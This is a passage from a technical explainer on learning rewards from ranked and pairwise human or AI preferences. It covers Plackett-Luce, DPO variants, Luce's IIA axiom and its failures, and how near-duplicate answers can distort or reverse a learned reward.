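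A robotics experiment comes closer to equal labelling effort. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks, with a vision-language model (a model that reads both images and text) as the rater. In each training round, the rater answered four requests, each to pick the better of two images or to rank three, four or five images by progress on the task. The table gives the average success rate over five runs.

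| Request | Loss | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick from 2 | Pairwise | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rank 3 | Full likelihood | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rank 3 | Split into pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rank 4 | Full likelihood | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rank 4 | Split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rank 5 | Full likelihood | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rank 5 | Split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |

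Each ranking contains three to ten comparisons, so rankings should have easily beaten single pairs for the same number of requests. They did better only on the door-closing task, where the standard errors were large (13 to 22 percentage points). On the other two tasks, pairs did about as well as the best rankings. The full likelihood beat splitting rankings into pairs in three of the nine matched comparisons and lost in six. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, although with only five runs per method, a real difference could easily go undetected.

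With fewer requests (one ranking of three images per round instead of four), the drawer success rate fell to 49% under the full likelihood and 55% with pair-splitting, and some runs failed completely. Katkuri and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Lee, Yi and Oh that longer rankings can make learning more efficient when the items are informative, but they found that splitting rankings into pairs worked better in practice.

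Full rankings look more attractive when raters don't have to produce them. In *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) started with an accurate description of a video and had a language model add errors one at a time. Each new caption keeps all the earlier errors, so the correct order is known. This also avoids forcing an order on captions that have none. For a picture of an empty table, "a bowl of fruit on a table" and "a pitcher of water on a table" are both wrong, and neither is clearly worse.

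Two vision-language models were trained on about 8,000 ranked chains of captions from each of two video collections, and another language model scored the captions they produced out of ten. On relevance, ranked DPO scored 0.09 to 0.13 points higher than pairwise DPO. Pairwise DPO used only the top two captions of each chain, so part of that gain could come from training on more text. Ranked DPO also scored 0.07 to 0.11 points higher than a method that used the whole chain but treated every caption after the first as equally bad. This comparison is fairer, and it suggests that the order itself helped a little.

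### Ranking the comparisons instead of the answers

A pairwise verdict records which option a rater prefers, but not how strongly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) recovers some of this information by applying the Plackett-Luce model to the comparisons themselves. People often decide faster when one option is clearly better, so the method ranks comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the two options a larger score gap in faster comparisons. It ranks comparisons only within a group, such as a single rater's verdicts, because some people are slower overall.

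Suppose a rater prefers the forecast joke to the cloud joke in 1.2 seconds and to the umbrella joke in 2.3 seconds. If the model scores the forecast, umbrella and cloud jokes 1.386, 0.693 and 0, the gaps for these two comparisons are 1.386 and 0.693 respectively. The method ranks an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero last, which pushes the model to make every real gap positive. Exponentiating the three gaps gives worths of 4, 2 and 1, so the model assigns the observed order of comparisons a probability of 8/21. If a group contains only one real comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

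In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model using 61% to 83% of the data. It did not work when Kaufmann and colleagues tested it with real response times from MultiPref, a set of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. Those response times were a poor guide to preference strength. One possible reason is that the workers also had to fill in ratings and justifications, which took up much of the recorded time.

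Ranking pairs by how far their four raters agreed worked better, raising the score on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. A model trained this way also matched the ordinary model with about 30% fewer pairs. This is a saving for a developer who already has several verdicts per pair, but one starting from nothing would have to pay for four verdicts on each pair and might do better to spend the money on new pairs. Asking raters whether their preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could have been chance.

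### Does training need the full order, or the gaps?

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) questions whether the Plackett-Luce loss is the right training objective, arguing that later steps need only the correct order of answers. If a chatbot writes 16 jokes and shows the user the one with the highest score, any scores that rank the jokes correctly will select the same one. An ordinary classifier that predicts whether an answer won or lost its comparison might then be enough, without a theory of how people choose.

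Only the order of the scores matters when picking the best of 16 jokes, but training with a KL penalty also uses the gaps between them. Suppose the frozen copy is equally likely to write the forecast joke and the cloud joke, and β is 1. Under the formula for the best policy, a score gap of 1.386 makes the trained policy four times as likely to write the forecast joke, and a gap of 2.772 makes it 16 times as likely, although the order is the same. A developer can raise β to undo a stretch that multiplies every gap by the same amount, but not one that affects some gaps more than others. Gaps also matter when outcomes are uncertain. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of choosing between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. The order of the outcomes is not enough to decide between them.

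*Hard Preference Sampling* (2025) raises a different concern, that the Plackett-Luce loss handles harmful answers badly and wastes computation. Suppose a rater ranks three answers to a dangerous request, putting a refusal first and two harmful answers second and third. If the three scores start out equal, the full ranking loss pushes them by +0.667, +0.167 and −0.833, so the score of the less harmful bad answer rises. A loss that uses only the top choice pushes them by +0.667, −0.333 and −0.333, so the gap between the refusal and the second answer grows twice as fast. *Hard Preference Sampling* likewise focuses on separating the best answer from all the others, with extra weight on rejected answers that closely resemble it.

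The order of the lower-ranked responses is more useful for some tasks than for others. A video caption with one error is better than one with five, and the caption experiments found a small benefit from training on that difference. But if two responses both give instructions for making a weapon, a developer wants the policy to produce neither, so their order is of little use.

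## What is independence of irrelevant alternatives, and do people's choices obey it?

Every fit of the Plackett-Luce model so far, from NASCAR drivers to ranked DPO, relies on one assumption about how people choose. Luce stated it as an axiom in 1959. Let S and T be two lists that both contain the answers x and y, and let P(x | S) be the probability that a rater picks x from list S. The axiom requires that

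P(x | S) / P(y | S) = P(x | T) / P(y | T).

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), in Luce's sense, requires the odds of choosing x over y to stay the same, whatever else is on the list.

Dividing an answer's worth by the total worth, a rule machine-learning researchers call the *softmax*, satisfies the axiom. For any list S containing x and y, P(x | S) is w(x)/total and P(y | S) is w(y)/total. Dividing the first by the second cancels the total and leaves w(x)/w(y), which doesn't depend on the list.

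The converse also holds for any choice rule that never gives an option a probability of zero. Let U be the complete list of options and let the worth w(x) be P(x | U). By the axiom, the odds between x and y on any shorter list S are also w(x)/w(y), so the probabilities on S are proportional to the worths. Since they add up to one, each must equal the option's worth divided by the total worth on S, which is the softmax rule. Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen note in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking* that the axiom implies the Plackett-Luce model when combined with Luce's "ranking postulate", the idea that people rank by choosing repeatedly.

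The axiom greatly reduces the data a developer needs. By Yellott's count, n options can form 2ⁿ − (n + 1) lists of two or more, so nine answers can form 502 lists. Describing how a rater chooses from all of them takes 1,793 separate probabilities without any assumption, but only eight numbers with the axiom.

### Dog, cat and feline

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple case in which the axiom fails. A chatbot has to guess a person's favourite pet, and half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If "dog" and "cat" have equal scores, the softmax correctly gives each a probability of 1/2. If "feline" is added with the same score, all three get 1/3, although half of people still prefer dogs.

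But "feline" means the same as "cat", so people who chose "dog" have no reason to switch. A sensible prediction is 1/2 for "dog" and 1/4 each for "cat" and "feline". The odds of "dog" against "cat" would then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates the axiom.

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. He imagined a listener who chooses a Debussy quartet over a Beethoven symphony three times in five, and who is indifferent between two recordings of the symphony under different conductors. The axiom implies that, when offered all three records, the listener picks Debussy with probability 3/7. The listener would therefore choose Beethoven with probability 4/7, despite preferring Debussy to either recording.

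Transport researchers call the problem the red-bus, blue-bus paradox. In Bierlaire's version, from *Nested logit*, a car and a bus take equally long and travellers care only about time, so half of them drive. Some buses are red and others are blue. If a model treats the two colours as separate options, the softmax predicts that only a third of travellers will drive.

Duplicates distort the predicted chances only when some options have more copies than others. In Yellott's example of ten cups each of coffee, tea and milk, the chance of choosing coffee is the same as with one cup of each, because every drink has the same number of copies. With one cup of coffee, ten cups of tea and equal worths, the softmax gives coffee a chance of 1/11, although the real choice is still between coffee and tea.

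Xu and colleagues conclude that people's preferences over text violate the axiom, because almost any message has others that are virtually equivalent to it. A language model that writes four jokes about rain for the same prompt may well produce the same joke in two wordings, and in some data formats such near-duplicates can reverse the learned reward.

### Luce's condition and Arrow's condition

Kenneth Arrow gave the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" to a different condition in 1951. His condition applies to voting rules, which combine many people's rankings into one group ranking. It requires that whether the group ranks x above y depend only on how each voter orders x and y.

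Counting first places violates Arrow's condition. In the earlier example of ten people ranking rain jokes, the cloud joke had four first places, and the forecast and Monday jokes had three each. Suppose the three people who put the Monday joke first now move it below the forecast joke. Nobody has changed how they rank the cloud joke against the forecast joke, but the forecast joke now has six first places and overtakes the cloud joke.

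Luce's condition applies when the same people choose from a changed list, whereas Arrow's applies when some people's opinions change but the list doesn't. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no voting rule can meet his condition if it always produces a ranking, respects unanimous preferences and gives no single voter complete control. Ordering answers by their fitted scores is a voting rule of this kind, so it breaks Arrow's condition even if every rater obeys Luce's. The rest of this section is about Luce's condition.

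### A crowd can break the condition when none of its members do

Suppose everyone in a crowd chooses by the softmax rule. Half are dog lovers, who give "dog" a worth of 9 and "cat" and "feline" a worth of 1 each. The other half are cat lovers, who give "dog" a worth of 1 and "cat" and "feline" a worth of 9 each.

| | "Dog", from dog and cat | "Dog", from all three | "Cat", from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
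| Dog lovers | 90% | 81.8% | 9.1% |
| Cat lovers | 10% | 5.3% | 47.4% |
| Whole crowd | 50% | 43.5% | 28.2% |

With or without "feline" on the list, the odds of "dog" against "cat" are 9:1 among dog lovers and 1:9 among cat lovers. But adding "feline" raises the odds for the whole crowd from 1:1 to about 1.5:1, because it takes most of its votes from cat lovers, who are also the main supporters of "cat". If both groups had stronger preferences, the crowd's choices would approach the sensible split of 1/2 for "dog" and 1/4 each for "cat" and "feline".

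The same thing can happen without synonyms. If the people who like one pun like them all, a second pun on the list will take votes mainly from the cloud joke and few from the forecast joke.

A violation of Luce's condition in pooled choices therefore doesn't by itself establish that any individual violates it. Establishing that requires either many choices from the same person or an effect that no mixture of people who each obey the condition could produce.

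### Experiments on individual choice

In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky published experiments in which each participant chose many times from pairs and triples of options. In each triple, two options resembled each other. In one task, participants judged which pattern contained more dots, and their choices fit Luce's condition well. In the other two tasks, they chose between college applicants (described by scores for intelligence and motivation) and between gambles. In those tasks the condition failed as in the dog and cat example, because an added option took a disproportionate share of choices from the option it resembled. Psychologists call this the *similarity effect*.

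To explain it, Tversky proposed that people choose by elimination. In Ragain and Ugander's summary, the chooser randomly picks a feature that some of the options have, removes every option without it, and repeats this until one is left. "Cat" and "feline" share all their relevant features, so they are kept or removed together. If the first feature is equally likely to favour dogs or cats, "dog" wins half the time on either list.

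The *decoy effect* is a more serious violation. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that people chose an option more often after the experimenters added a similar but clearly worse one. In the best-known example, from 2008, Dan Ariely offered 100 students subscriptions to *The Economist*, either online only for $59 or print and online together for $125. Of these, 32 chose the combined subscription. When he also offered print alone for $125, nobody took it, but 84 students chose the combined subscription. Adding the print-only option raised the odds of choosing combined over online-only about elevenfold.

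No mixture of people with noisy impressions could produce this result. If a new joke joins the list, the joke that made the strongest impression either stays ahead or loses to the new one, so the new joke can only take choices away from the old ones. Ragain and Ugander call this property *regularity*. It still holds when choices are averaged over a crowd, whether the noise is Gumbel, normal or correlated. A real decoy effect would therefore rule out a much larger family of models than Plackett-Luce.

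However, researchers dispute how common the effect is. In dozens of experiments reported in 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it reliably when numbers described the options, but it mostly vanished when people saw pictures or read verbal descriptions. The same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn found no reliable effect in most of roughly 90 tests. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect requires people to notice that the decoy is worse and to have no strong preference beforehand, and that many of the failed tests did not meet these conditions.

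Rain jokes don't have numerical quality ratings, so on this evidence a decoy effect is less likely for jokes than for subscriptions. It could still occur if the list included a spoiled copy of a joke, such as the forecast joke without its last word, because raters would easily see which version was better. The similarity effect is a more likely problem, since it requires only that people treat two jokes as substitutes.

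### Rankings of sushi and election candidates

Ragain and Ugander tested the assumption on real rankings by comparing Plackett-Luce with models that don't obey Luce's condition. Their data included the sushi rankings and the ballots from three Irish constituencies in the 2002 election, where voters could rank as many candidates as they liked. They fitted each model to four fifths of the rankings and calculated the probability it assigned to the remaining fifth, repeating this until every ranking had been used once for testing.

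The table compares Plackett-Luce with a *context-dependent model*, in which an option's score changes with the other options available. The middle columns show the average negative log-probability of the test rankings, so lower is better. The last column converts the difference into a probability ratio, where 2 means the context-dependent model typically gave a ranking twice the probability that Plackett-Luce did.

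| Data | Rankings | Plackett-Luce | Context-dependent | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 5,000 | 14.24 | 13.47 | 2.2 |
| Dublin North | 43,942 | 8.36 | 7.59 | 2.2 |
| Dublin West | 29,988 | 6.36 | 5.86 | 1.6 |
| Meath | 64,081 | 8.46 | 7.56 | 2.5 |
| Ten small collections | 5,116 | 5.52 | 5.54 | 1.0 |

A model that assigned equal probability to all 3,628,800 orders of the ten kinds of sushi would score 15.10. Plackett-Luce gives a typical ranking 2.4 times the probability that this uniform model does, and the context-dependent model gives it 5.1 times. So Plackett-Luce captures some of the pattern in people's sushi preferences but misses much of it.

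In the elections, all the models predicted the first pick about equally well, and the improvement came from later picks. This makes sense, because every voter in a constituency makes the first pick from the same list of candidates, and Luce's condition only restricts how choices change between lists. Ragain and Ugander suggest that many voters rank the candidates of one party and then stop, so once a voter has picked one candidate, others from the same party become more likely to come next.

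Party loyalty could produce this pattern even if every voter obeyed Luce's condition, just as the mixture of dog and cat lovers did. The data are therefore good evidence against using one set of worths for a whole electorate, but weak evidence about how any one voter chooses. The same applies when a reward model learns one set of scores from many raters' pooled rankings.

### Letting similar answers compete with each other

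The *nested logit* model puts similar options into groups called nests. Within a nest N, the probability of choosing x is

P(x | N) = e^(s(x)/λ) / (sum of e^(s(y)/λ) over the options y in N).

The probability that the choice comes from nest N is proportional to the sum in this fraction's denominator, raised to the power λ. The number λ lies between 0 and 1, and lower values mean the options in the nest are closer substitutes.

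If "cat" and "feline" share a nest, "dog" has its own, and all scores are zero, then "dog" has probability 1/(1 + 2^λ). When λ is 1, the model is the ordinary softmax and this probability is 1/3. It rises to about 41% when λ is 0.5 and approaches 1/2 as λ approaches 0. Luce's condition still holds inside each nest, so adding or removing "dog" doesn't change the odds of "cat" against "feline".

The formula is quick to compute and adds only one parameter per nest, but the developer has to know which options belong together. This is easy for buses, but a language model writes new answers for every prompt, so the developer would need another program to group them. Any grouping errors would affect the scores. Estimating λ also requires varied lists, including some with both members of a nest and some with only one. The log-likelihood may have more than one peak, so a fit can stop at one that isn't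 the highest.

A more flexible approach is to let the noise in a rater's impressions be correlated. According to the documentation for Stata, a statistics program, the plausibility of Luce's condition hinges on whether the noise is independent across options. A passing mood that makes "cat" appealing should make "feline" appealing too, so here it is not. The *multinomial probit* model draws all the noise terms ε from a joint normal distribution that allows such correlations, and sets

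P(x | S) = the probability that s(x) + ε(x) is greater than s(y) + ε(y) for every other y in S.

When "dog", "cat" and "feline" have equal scores and uncorrelated noise of equal size, "dog" wins with probability 1/3. If the noise for "cat" and "feline" is correlated, that probability rises to 38% at a correlation of 0.5, 45% at 0.9 and exactly 50% at 1. This approach has no hard boundaries between groups, so it can treat two jokes as slightly similar or nearly identical.

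A ranking of nine answers involves 36 correlations, one for each pair. A developer could not estimate them separately for every prompt, so they would have to come from some measure of how similar two texts are. The probabilities are also integrals, as in Thurstone's model. Train, in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, describes simulation as researchers' response to computers' inability to do such integration. In the simplest form of simulation, the computer draws the noise many times and counts how often each option wins. With 10,000 draws, an estimate near 1/2 has a standard error of half a percentage point. Training a reward model this way would mean repeating the simulation for every pick in every ranking, at every training step.

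### Letting the list change the scores

The context-dependent model that did well on sushi and elections doesn't use correlated noise. Each option x has a feature vector a(x) and a context vector b(x), which are lists of d numbers. The probability of choosing x from S is proportional to

exp( sum of a(x)·b(y) over the options y in S ).

The product a(x)·b(y) is how much the presence of y adds to the score of x. Ranking works by repeated selection, as in Plackett-Luce, except that the scores change each time an option leaves the list.

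This model can fix the pet example. Suppose "cat" and "feline" each lower the other's score by ln 2, or 0.693, and all other effects are zero. When the options are "dog" and "cat", each has probability 1/2. Adding "feline" leaves each cat word with half the worth of "dog", so the probabilities become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. But a third synonym with the same effects would cut each cat word's worth to a quarter of that of "dog" and raise the probability of "dog" to 4/7. This happens because the model has learned how pairs of words interact, but not that all the cat words mean the same thing.

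Unlike models based on noisy impressions, the context-dependent model can also represent a decoy effect, because one option can raise another's score. This flexibility needs more data. With d = 8, the model has 192 parameters for the 12 candidates in Dublin North, while Plackett-Luce has 12. It did no better than Plackett-Luce on the ten small collections of rankings. With d = 4, it has half as many parameters and did almost as well as with d = 8 on the sushi and election data.

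Policy training also requires scoring a new joke on its own, but under this model a joke has no score until someone specifies the rest of the list. A developer could pick a standard list for comparison, but the rewards would then depend on that choice.

Breaking Luce's condition doesn't guarantee that a model handles duplicates sensibly. Ragain and Ugander also tested a *pairwise choice Markov chain*, which imagines the chooser's eye darting between options. The eye jumps from x to y at a rate q(x, y), and the probability of choosing x is the share of time that the eye spends on it in the long run. These probabilities balance the flow away from each option with the flow towards it:

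P(x | S) × (sum of q(x, y) over the other options y) = sum of P(y | S) × q(y, x) over the same options.

This model doesn't obey Luce's condition in general, and it scored 5.20 on the ten small collections, better than both models in the table. But it again gives "dog" a probability of 1/3 if "dog" and "cat" are equally likely as a pair and "feline" behaves exactly like "cat". The jump rates to and from "dog" must then all be equal, so with three options the balance for "dog" is 2P = 1 − P, where P is its probability, and P = 1/3.

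### Mallows models and RCPO

A *Mallows model* uses a central ranking, which represents the true order of the options, and a number φ between 0 and 1, instead of scores. The probability of any ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is its distance from the central ranking, usually measured as the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. People nearly always give the central ranking when φ is close to 0, and rank almost at random when it is close to 1.

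Repeated selection also produces the Mallows model, as Ragain and Ugander explain. At each pick, an option's probability is proportional to φ raised to the number of remaining options that the central ranking places above it. Suppose the central ranking is forecast (A), umbrella (B), cloud (C) and φ is 1/2. The first pick is A, B or C with probability 4/7, 2/7 or 1/7, as in the earlier Plackett-Luce example with worths of 4, 2 and 1. If B is picked first, A then beats C with probability 2/3 under the Mallows model, compared with 4/5 under Plackett-Luce. Removing B changes the odds of A against C from 4:1 to 2:1, so the Mallows model violates Luce's condition.

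This violation depends on how many options lie between A and C in the central ranking, not on how similar the options are, so the Mallows model doesn't solve the problem of "cat" and "feline". If φ is close to 1, adding "feline" cuts the probability of "dog" from about 1/2 to about 1/3, as before.

Fitting the model is also hard. The central ranking is discrete, so gradient descent can't adjust it in small steps. Finding the best one is NP-hard even with only four observed rankings, which means no known method is guaranteed to do it quickly for large problems. Ragain and Ugander used a quick approximation, which scored 34.94 on the sushi data (lower is better), far worse than the 15.10 for random guessing. They attribute this partly to how quickly the model's probabilities shrink for unusual rankings, which people often give.

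In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) introduce Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), which trains a policy directly, as DPO does, without searching for a central ranking. RCPO works with many choice models. The developer substitutes the reward implied by the policy, β ln(π/π₀), into the chosen model's formula. With Gumbel noise, this gives the Plackett-Luce form of DPO. Tang and Feng list nested logit and correlated normal noise as other options, but their experiments compare only two, Gumbel noise and a Mallows model.

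They use a variant of the Mallows model with a different distance, for which the probability of choosing x from a list of K answers has a simple formula:

P(x | S) = φ^d / (1 + φ + … + φ^(K−1)),

where d is the number of answers on the list that rank above x. The policy's implied rewards supply the order. For a top choice, the loss is then −ln φ times the number of rejected answers to which the policy gives a higher implied reward than the chosen one. A count changes in jumps and gives no gradient, so Tang and Feng replace each jump with a smooth S-shaped curve. They also estimate φ separately for each prompt, using an approximation based on entropy (a measure of uncertainty).

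The smoothed Mallows loss gives much less weight than DPO to labels that strongly contradict the policy's implied rewards. Suppose the implied reward for the rejected answer is 4 points higher than for the chosen one. DPO raises the chosen answer relative to the rejected one with a strength of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The Mallows loss does so with a strength of only 0.018, compared with 0.25 when the two answers are level (both before multiplying by −ln φ). This limits the damage from mistaken labels, but it also slows learning when the labels are right and the policy is badly wrong.

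Tang and Feng trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several methods. The table shows how often another language model, acting as judge, preferred each trained model's answers to reference answers on three tests. The second column gives the AlpacaEval result adjusted for length, because judges tend to favour longer answers.

| Method | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
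|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 62.4% |
| Mallows, pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% | 66.3% |
| Plackett-Luce, top 2 of 5 | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 64.0% |
| Mallows, top 2 of 5 | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 68.9% |

With the same top-two data, the Mallows loss beat Plackett-Luce on every measure, although the Arena-Hard difference is within the margin of error. The two took almost the same time to train. The Mallows loss led DPO by 13 points on AlpacaEval, but by less than one point after the length adjustment, so longer answers probably account for much of the gain.

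The Mallows loss also beat DPO on three of the four measures when both were used to train only on pairs. A pair contains no third option, so relaxing Luce's condition can't explain that advantage. A more likely reason is that surprising data changes the model less under the Mallows loss.

Haldar and colleagues also compared RCPO's Mallows loss with ranked DPO. Its win rates were 2 to 14 percentage points higher than ranked DPO's across their four models. In both experiments, the same existing reward model ranked the answers by scoring each one separately. Adding a near-duplicate to a list could not change how the model ordered the other answers, so these rankings contained none of the similarity effects that Tversky found in people.

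## How can near-duplicate answers reverse the learned reward?

People treat two wordings of the same joke as one option, but the Plackett-Luce model treats them as two. Suppose a policy writes the forecast joke in two wordings:

- "They said a ten percent chance of rain. / I met all ten percent on the way to work."
- "The forecast gave a ten percent chance of rain. / All ten percent fell on my way to work."

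It also writes the cloud joke. No rater has a preference between the two wordings of the forecast joke. Sixty percent of raters prefer either wording to the cloud joke, and the other 40% prefer the cloud joke.

Xu and colleagues call this a *dichotomy model*. There are two kinds of answer and two kinds of people, and each person gets a reward of 1 from one kind of answer and 0 from the other. Real audiences are more varied, but this model can be solved by hand. A reward model meant to reflect the majority should score the forecast joke higher, but whether it does depends on what the developer asks the raters to do.

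### The same opinions in three formats

Suppose first that each rater picks the best of the three answers. The raters who prefer the forecast joke split evenly between its two wordings, so each wording gets 30% of the choices and the cloud joke gets 40%. Worths of 3, 3 and 4 reproduce these shares exactly. Each forecast wording therefore has 3/4 the worth of the cloud joke, so the cloud joke ranks first even though 60% of raters prefer the forecast joke. Xu and colleagues use this example to show that honest answers can produce a wrong reward. Adding raters would not correct the ratio between the worths, because it would only make the estimate of the same wrong ratio more precise.

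Now suppose the raters compare the answers in pairs. They prefer each forecast wording to the cloud joke 60% of the time, and they split evenly between the two wordings. A worth of 3 for each forecast wording and 2 for the joke reproduces all three results, so the ratio of forecast to joke is 3/2 and the model ranks them in the right order.

Xu and colleagues do not work out the case of full rankings, but the Plackett-Luce likelihood gives an answer for the same raters. Let each forecast wording have worth w and the cloud joke worth 1. A forecast fan picks one wording first, with probability w/(2w + 1), and then the other wording over the cloud joke, with probability w/(w + 1). A cloud fan picks the cloud joke first, with probability 1/(2w + 1), and then chooses between two equal wordings, which has probability 1/2 whatever w is. Weighting these by 60% and 40%, the average log-likelihood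 is

1.2 ln w − ln(2w + 1) − 0.6 ln(w + 1) + a constant.

The likelihood peaks where 1.2 = 2w/(2w + 1) + 0.6w/(w + 1). At w = 2 the right-hand side is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, so the fitted ratio is 2. The order is right again, but the gap is too large. A forecast fan picks a forecast joke over the cloud joke twice, and the model treats the second pick as new evidence even though it is predictable from the first. A cloud fan chooses between the cloud joke and the forecast jokes only once.

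The same reasoning gives the support, p, that the forecast joke needs to get the higher score. With top choices, each wording gets p/2 of the votes and the cloud joke gets 1 − p, so p must exceed 2/3. With pairs, p must exceed 1/2. With full rankings, the two jokes have equal scores when 2p = 2/3 + p/2, so p must exceed 4/9.

| Format | Worth of a forecast wording relative to the cloud joke, at 60% support | Support needed for the higher score |
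|---|---|---|
| Top choice | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Pairs | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| Full ranking | 2 | 4/9 |

So a second wording hurts a joke when raters pick only a favourite and helps it when they rank everything. With 45% support, the forecast joke would lose a straight vote against the cloud joke but still get the higher score from full rankings. When raters pick only a favourite, each extra wording increases the support the joke needs to get the higher score, to 75% with three wordings and 90% with nine.

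A developer who collects full rankings can avoid this error by splitting them into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Each ranking puts both forecast wordings above the cloud joke or both below it, so the pairs comparing a forecast with the joke still divide 60 to 40, and the ratio is 3/2. Splitting helps here because the Plackett-Luce model is wrong, but it loses some information when the model holds.

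Letting raters reject everything doesn't remove the problem. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes a reward model fitted to choices among several answers plus an option to refuse them all. It accepts IIA as a tolerable approximation there, but notes that tasks with correlated alternatives would need a richer model. Suppose that 48% of raters like the forecast joke, 32% like the cloud joke and 20% reject both. With one wording of the forecast joke, the odds of choosing it over rejection are 48 to 20, or 2.4 to 1. With two wordings that split its supporters evenly, the odds for each are 1.2 to 1, so the joke looks half as acceptable even though raters' opinions of it haven't changed.

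### Lists written by the policy

In ordinary training, the policy generates the answers, so it determines how many near-duplicates appear on a list. Xu and colleagues also analyse this case. Suppose each list contains K answers sampled independently from the policy, and a share q of the policy's answers are of the type most people prefer.

Lists with only one type of answer are no evidence about which type is better. On a mixed list, someone who likes the majority type always picks it, so it wins with probability p, its share of support. If the two types had equal worth, the model would expect the majority type to win in proportion to its places on the list. The fit therefore gives it the higher score only if p exceeds its average share of the places on mixed lists. That threshold is

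F = (q − q^K)/(1 − q^K − (1 − q)^K).

The denominator is the probability that a list is mixed, and the numerator is the majority type's average share of places, counting only the mixed lists.

| Answers per list | F when q is 50% | F when q is 80% | F when q is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

With pairs, the threshold is always 1/2, because a mixed pair has one answer of each type. With longer lists, a policy that already favours the majority answer makes the bias worse, because it fills the lists with versions of that answer. Those versions split the majority's votes, while the rare minority answer gets all the votes of its supporters.

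This could undo successful training. Suppose 60% of people prefer the forecast joke and a policy initially writes it half the time. Top choices from lists of four give the forecast joke the higher score, so training makes it more common. Once the policy writes it more than about 68% of the time, top choices from new lists of four give the cloud joke the higher score, so the next round of training makes the forecast joke less common. With lists of three, the switch comes at 80%. Developers who collect fresh comparisons from each new version of the policy would be the most exposed.

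As the list grows very long, F approaches q. A type of answer then outscores its rival only if its share of supporters exceeds its share of the list, so the score measures whether an answer is under-supplied instead of whether people prefer it.

### An experiment on one prompt

Xu and colleagues also tested the prediction on a neural network. They trained reward models based on PaLM 2 XXS, a very small Google language model, using 800 queries about a single prompt, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. The reward models trained on pairs of answers were about 70% accurate. Those trained on sets of four were less than 50% accurate, which is worse than chance, even though each query showed twice as many answers.

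Listing several versions of the same answer can reverse the learned reward. Suppose 40% of people prefer the minority answer to the majority one. It then wins 2/5 of their pairwise comparisons, which corresponds to worths of 2 for the minority answer and 3 for the majority answer. If the list contains the minority answer and three versions of the majority answer, IIA implies that the minority answer's share falls to 2/(2 + 3 + 3 + 3) = 2/11, or 18%. But its supporters still choose it, so its share stays at 40%, while the three versions split the other 60%. To fit those shares, the model must give the minority answer twice the worth of each version of the majority answer.

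The experiment used one prompt and one small model, with no human raters, and nobody appears to have repeated it. The 2024 version was an oral presentation at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on the experiment, which is weak evidence about how often real preference data contain enough near-duplicates to reverse a reward.

A language model used as the rater may not split its choices among near-duplicates as people do. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested this for Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option it is given. The researchers registered their plan in advance, tried the options in every order, and repeated runs to measure random variation. Every added option changed the odds between the correct answer and its main rival by more than the random variation between runs. Similar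 options took probability from each other, but only partly, so Jev's behavior fell between the softmax rule and that of a chooser who treats copies as one option. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option removed the dependence on the other options listed but made Jev less accurate.

These results suggest that a developer who replaces people with an AI rater can't assume that Luce's condition will hold. Because Jev is not GPT-4, they neither confirm nor undermine the PaLM experiment.

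### When every wording adds probability

Pairwise comparisons gave the right order of scores in the two-joke example. But Xu and colleagues show that some methods that train the policy without a separate reward model can still fail on pairwise comparisons, because they don't account for how many wordings each answer has.

*Inclusive learning* uses one language model as both policy and reward model. An answer's worth is simply the probability that the model writes it. Suppose the forecast joke has ten possible wordings and the cloud joke has n. Sixty percent of people prefer the forecast joke, so fitting the pairs makes each forecast wording 1.5 times as probable as each cloud wording. The total for the forecast joke is proportional to 10 × 1.5 = 15 and the total for the cloud joke to n, so the policy writes the forecast joke with probability

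15/(15 + n).

With ten wordings of each joke, the policy writes the more popular joke 60% of the time, matching the audience's preference. This falls to 50% when the cloud joke has 15 wordings, and to 13% when it has 100. The reward still fits every pairwise preference perfectly, but the policy now mostly writes the cloud joke, which most people like less.

*SLiC* (sequence likelihood calibration) has the same weakness. It adjusts the policy until the log-probability of the preferred answer exceeds that of the rejected one by a set margin. Even when raters disagree, the loss keeps falling until the joke that most of them prefer leads by the full margin. If the margin is 1, each forecast wording ends up e (about 2.7) times as probable as each cloud wording. Ten forecast wordings are then as probable in total as about 27 cloud wordings, so the cloud joke becomes the more likely output once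 it has 28. This calculation leaves out the extra term that developers add to keep the policy close to its starting point.

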